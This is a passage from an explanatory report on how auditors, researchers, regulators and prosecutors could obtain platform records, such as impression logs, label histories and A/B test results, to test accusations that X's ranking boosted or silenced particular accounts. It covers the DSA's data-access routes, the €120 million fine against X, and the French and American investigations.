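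Besides comparing files, a useful review would choose past feed requests at random, obtain all the data X's system had at those moments, run the public code on it, and compare the results with the feeds X delivered. If an unpublished rule had changed one feed in 100, a sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly include an altered feed. If the rule concerned a single author and changed one feed in 100,000, a sample of that size would miss it 99% of the time. To test an accusation about one account, reviewers should sample requests in which that account's posts were among the candidates.

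Even if the reviewers' copy matched X's results perfectly, a label on the account could still have silenced it. Suppose the public code hides every post with a certain label, and an employee has put that label on Senator Smith's account. The reviewers' copy would hide her posts just as X did, because the label is part of the data they fed into it. To find the cause, they would have to look up when the label appeared in X's database, and who or what put it there.

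## Using legal powers to get platform records

Platforms keep internal records of labels, views and rule changes, which help them trace faults and decide which changes to adopt. Researchers, regulators and prosecutors can demand some of these records by law, more easily in the European Union than in the United States. Account owners have a narrower right to reasons for the platform's decisions and to personal data, which covers only their own accounts.

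### The records that would answer an accusation

An impression log lists each time the app showed a post, with the date, the viewer and the place where it appeared. Totalled by source, it shows where an account lost its readers. These are invented daily figures for Senator Smith:

| Where people saw her posts | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| For You, her followers | 40,000 | 38,000 |
| For You, people who don't follow her | 50,000 | 4,000 |
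| Following feed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Search, her own page and links | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 52,000 |

Of the 48,000 views she lost, 46,000 were from people who don't follow her. The platform has almost stopped recommending her, which could be because of a visibility label or because strangers lost interest. A detailed log would help to distinguish these causes by recording how often her posts were candidates for a feed and which filter removed them.

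The label history lists every visibility label on the account and its posts, when each one began and ended, and which rule or employee applied it. If a spam filter labeled Smith and 3,000 other accounts on the same day, that would count against the claim that the platform singled her out. A label that an employee put on her alone would nearly prove it.

A change log gives the date, author and stated reason for each change to the ranking, and it has to include changes to settings as well as code. The log can also clear a platform. For example, if nobody changed anything relevant between 20 February and 10 March, an auditor should look more closely at Smith's posts and her audience.

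Platforms usually try a change on some of their users first, in an A/B test. Suppose a platform applies a new rule to a million randomly chosen users and keeps the old rule for another million. In one week, 10,000 users under the old rule see posts by Smith, a politician, and 6,000 under the new rule do. The new rule has cut her reach by 40%, a gap too large to be due to chance. The internal report on the test may also show whether managers knew, before they approved the change, which politicians would lose reach.

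The company selects what it hands over, so the auditor needs to check whether anything is missing and can use recorded feeds to do so. If volunteers' browsers captured 60 appearances of Smith's posts in the first week of March, the impression log should contain all 60.

### Public data from Meta, TikTok and X

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The Commission added Reddit to its list of these platforms in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

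Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, and those at non-profit organisations also qualify. This data was easier to get before X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

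Meta now offers its Content Library, and TikTok offers its Research API. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, checked both against what users see. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, they ran test accounts on Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed and saved every post with all its accompanying data. They then requested the same posts through the research interfaces.

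| | Meta's Content Library (Instagram) | TikTok's Research API |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that researchers could not get | 49% of those users saw, because their authors had too few followers | 18% to 23% within weeks, and about twice that for political posts |
| Data fields for each post | 100 of the 236 sent to a browser | 32 of the 186 sent to a browser |

Most of the missing fields concerned the platforms' own decisions, including moderation labels, marks showing that a post had been ranked lower or made harder to share, and labels for AI-made content. An auditor looking for hidden restrictions would want these fields most. The interfaces also take up to four days to add new posts, so they miss Instagram Stories and live streams, which disappear sooner. Collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts would use up Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week.

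The missing posts can distort a comparison as well as shrink the sample. Suppose Smith publishes ten videos. Eight get 10,000 views each, and the other two get 100,000 each before the platform removes them. The interface returns only the eight, so her average appears to be 10,000 views when it was 28,000. A researcher might conclude that she never had much reach.

X sells access to its data through a similar interface, and the Pro tier costs $5,000 a month. Customers get a post's public counts, including its views, but not its visibility labels, ranking scores or place in anyone's For You feed. Like Meta and TikTok, X doesn't tell researchers how many of a post's views came from recommendations. Nobody seems to have measured how much of what X's users see is missing from the paid data.

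Bekavac and Palmieri's method also suggests a way to fill gaps in the official data. The test accounts' browsers received the fields that Meta and TikTok left out of their research interfaces. An auditor who saves everything a browser receives may therefore find a mark on a post that is missing from the official data, if the platform allows auditors to collect data this way.

### The €120 million fine

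On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The total comprised €45 million for deceptive paid check marks, €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data, and €35 million for an advertisement archive that outsiders could not search reliably. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the problems with the check marks and the archive, and *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (Cases of Note, 2025) gives the three amounts. None of the grounds concerned how X ranks posts, so the fine is not evidence that X boosted or silenced any particular account.

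The Commission found that X interpreted eligibility for data access too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly, and limited how much data researchers could get and for how long. X's contracts also forbade researchers from collecting posts independently.

X's first proposals to fix this were inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised plan in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists free access for eligible researchers, faster screening and new terms that no longer prohibit them from scraping (collecting public pages with software). X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient as a whole.

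The promise on scraping is the most useful one for auditors, but X promised only to drop the ban from its terms. It could still block scraping software or suspend the accounts that run it. X has also appealed against the fine, and in September 2026 the American government asked to intervene on its side (Rakt, 2026, *L’administration Trump veut défendre le réseau social X devant la justice européenne*). If the EU court annuls the decision, X may have less reason to keep its promises.

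### Vetted access to internal records

Impression logs and experiment results are not public, so researchers need the second route, in Article 40(4). Applications opened in late October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives examples of what researchers can request:

- histories of what individual users saw and reacted to
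- data used to personalise recommendations
- results of A/B tests
- changelogs of moderation systems, and archives of moderated posts and accounts

The list covers the impression logs, experiment results and label histories fairly well. It is less clear about changes to ranking weights, though it is not exhaustive. It also doesn't mention the names of employees who made changes, and a company would probably resist giving them, since the appeal judges in Amsterdam let X withhold employees' names from Mekić.

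The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers check whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, makes this a condition of applying.
2. They choose the records, with help from a catalogue that each platform must publish. They may also request data that the catalogue leaves out.
3. They apply through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base. The second of these regulators decides. Ireland's was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).
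4. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request for the data or to explain a refusal.
5. The platform can ask for changes on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.
6. If the platform rejects the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation, which the regulator is free to decline.

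Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* puts the longest wait at 175 working days: 80 for the decision, 30 for the platform's objections and 65 for mediation. The wait can be longer if the regulator extends the first period or either side goes to court.

The conditions are poorly suited to investigating an accusation about a single account. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, so a reporter would need a university partner. They must also be studying a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. A study of whether X's ranking treated candidates differently before the election could meet this condition, but a study of whether X silenced Senator Smith would not. The broader study's data would still include Smith if she were running in Europe.

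Goanta and Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian presidential election, and asked for posts from particular accounts, reported content and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026. Their paper *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also not justified the data and time frames well enough, or shown sufficient security.

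The two researchers openly acknowledge their mistakes, and they applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance. The rejection of their application is therefore better evidence of how much an application has to prove than of whether a regulator would release ranking data. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and data protection and security officers from the start. A refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*.

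Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on topics such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, nobody had yet obtained access. In June the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any platform to share data, and that it knew of one reported refusal.

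No approval appears to have become public since then. The regulator must post an overview of every formal request on the portal, so an approval would be hard to miss. Even an application made on the first day and contested at every stage should have finished by about July, so the length of the procedure alone no longer explains the lack of results. Nobody can say whether vetted access will produce records good enough to test an accusation of boosting or silencing until a platform delivers its first dataset.

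### What regulators can demand

Under the DSA, the Commission can on its own authority require a very large platform to supply documents, explain its algorithms, give access to its databases and submit to inspections. A platform that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, which gives it some reason to answer fully.

The Commission used these powers to examine X's ranking on 17 January 2025. It gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documents on the recommender system that builds the For You feed and on any recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents on further changes until the end of 2025, and demanded access to some of X's commercial interfaces so its staff could examine how accounts go viral. An auditor would want much the same material, starting with the records of changes.

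The preservation order applied to future changes, so it protects records of what X changed during 2025. It does not necessarily protect records from July 2024, when views of Musk's posts jumped, or from February 2023, when engineers reportedly multiplied the ranking scores of his posts.

In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X's recommender system to include the switch to ranking based on Grok. It does not appear to have ruled on the system by early December 2026, nearly three years after it opened proceedings against X in December 2023. The delay doesn't show whether X did anything wrong, and outsiders can't read the documents while the investigation continues.

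In November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a provisional finding against TikTok over "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows people more and more of the same harmful material. TikTok can still contest it. The finding concerns the feed's effect on viewers, so even a final decision might contain little about whether TikTok treats authors unequally.

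An account owner can complain to the regulator in their own country, which may pass the case to the regulator where the platform is based. But regulators choose which cases to pursue and look mainly for failures that affect many people. Anyone can also search the EU's Transparency Database, where platforms log their moderation decisions almost as they happen (European Commission, *FAQs DSA data access researchers*, 2025). The entries carry no personal data, so Smith can't look up her own account. But she could check whether the platform logged a sudden rise in visibility restrictions in the week her reach fell, which would point to a rule that affected many accounts at once.

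### What the yearly audits examine

Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the company met each of its duties under the DSA. The duties on ranking include explaining in the terms of service the main factors behind recommendations, offering a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and assessing the risks that the ranking system creates. The audited duties also include sending people reasons when the platform restricts their posts.

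A platform can meet all of these requirements and still treat one account unfairly. Suppose it restricted a million posts last year, including 20 by a user named Smith, and an auditor checks a random sample of 500 to see whether the users who wrote them got an explanation. The chance that the sample includes any of Smith's posts is about 1%. The sample may be large enough to judge the platform's usual practice, but it would probably contain no evidence of how the platform treated Smith.

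Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors of systemic risk have mostly checked only procedures. X received the only critical report in the first yearly round and then changed its auditor. Bekavac and Palmieri want the separate audit of X's new data access to compare what researchers receive with what users see, as they did in their own test. A similar test for ranking would require the auditor to rebuild a sample of feeds from X's logs, but the DSA doesn't specify such a test.

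### The French criminal case

Prosecutors can search a platform's offices as well as request documents. In January 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints, one from a member of parliament, that X had distorted French public debate by manipulating its algorithm. The prosecutor's office confirmed on 7 February that it was investigating, according to Reuters' *French prosecutors probe Musk's X over alleged algorithmic bias*.

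On 9 July 2025 the office asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate two possible organised-gang offences: tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. heise's *Manipulation* reports that the investigators wanted the algorithm and real-time data for experts to examine and that X refused to cooperate.

To prove the charge, prosecutors would have to show that someone at the platform distorted the system on purpose. Evidence that feeds lean one way would not be enough. Prosecutors may also have to persuade a court that a company can tamper with a system it owns, since offences of this kind more obviously apply to hackers than to owners who change their own software.

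In November 2025 the case expanded to include Holocaust denial by the Grok chatbot, and in January 2026 its sexual deepfakes of women and minors, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. These additions have no bearing on whether the feed favours anyone. News reports often combine them with the ranking allegations, so a reader who learns that French police searched X's offices might wrongly assume that they were looking only for the ranking code.

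| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2026 | Police search X's Paris offices, with Europol's help |
| 20 April 2026 | Musk does not appear for a voluntary interview |
| 7 May 2026 | The prosecutor hands the case to investigating judges |

The search took place more than a year after the complaints. By then the investigation also covered far-right content and Grok's images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In France, formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence and makes someone an official suspect, but it is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial.

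The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was then calling for this step in a book due out on 2 September. No later step seems to have become public by early December.

X denies wrongdoing and calls the case political. In 2025 it objected that it did not know the exact allegations, that two experts were biased against it, and that the label "organised gang" let police use wiretaps and other powers meant for drug cartels. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) quotes X calling the office searches "politicized" and "abusive". A prosecutor who argues in a book for action against a suspect gives X's complaint some support.

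The objection about the experts matters most for evidence about the algorithm, because somebody has to interpret the code and logs. A biased expert could treat an abandoned filter, or a flag that only counts posts, as proof of manipulation. If experts for both sides ran the same test on the same data, the judges would depend less on either expert's views. Political motives, if there were any, would not change what X's records contain.

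There is little public evidence about the algorithm. The prosecutor's office said in 2025 that reviews, findings by French researchers and contributions from public institutions had strengthened the suspicion, but it does not appear to have published them. What police found in Paris is not public either, and an office there may hold few records of ranking changes because X's engineers probably make them elsewhere. The case has so far shown that prosecutors take the accusation seriously, but it has not established whether the accusation is true.

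### The American inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025. It asked the public to describe how platforms had denied or degraded users' access to services because of their speech or affiliations, including through shadow bans, and accepted responses until 21 May 2025.

A call for comments collects reports from people who feel wronged. It can turn up patterns worth checking, such as many account owners losing reach in the same week, but it leaves out people whose reach held steady. Platforms did not have to hand over records in response, and the inquiry does not seem to have made any of their internal records public. The FTC can demand documents in a formal investigation of unfair or deceptive conduct. The most natural case would be against a company that broke a promise of equal treatment, and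 a label history would be central evidence in it.

American law also protects platforms' choices about what to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated the curated feeds of Facebook and YouTube as expression protected by the First Amendment, but did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company could therefore admit favouring one side and still have a constitutional defence. People who sue a platform over their reach must also overcome Section 230, which shields sites from liability for much of what they publish or remove. Courts often dismiss such cases before the company has to produce its logs.
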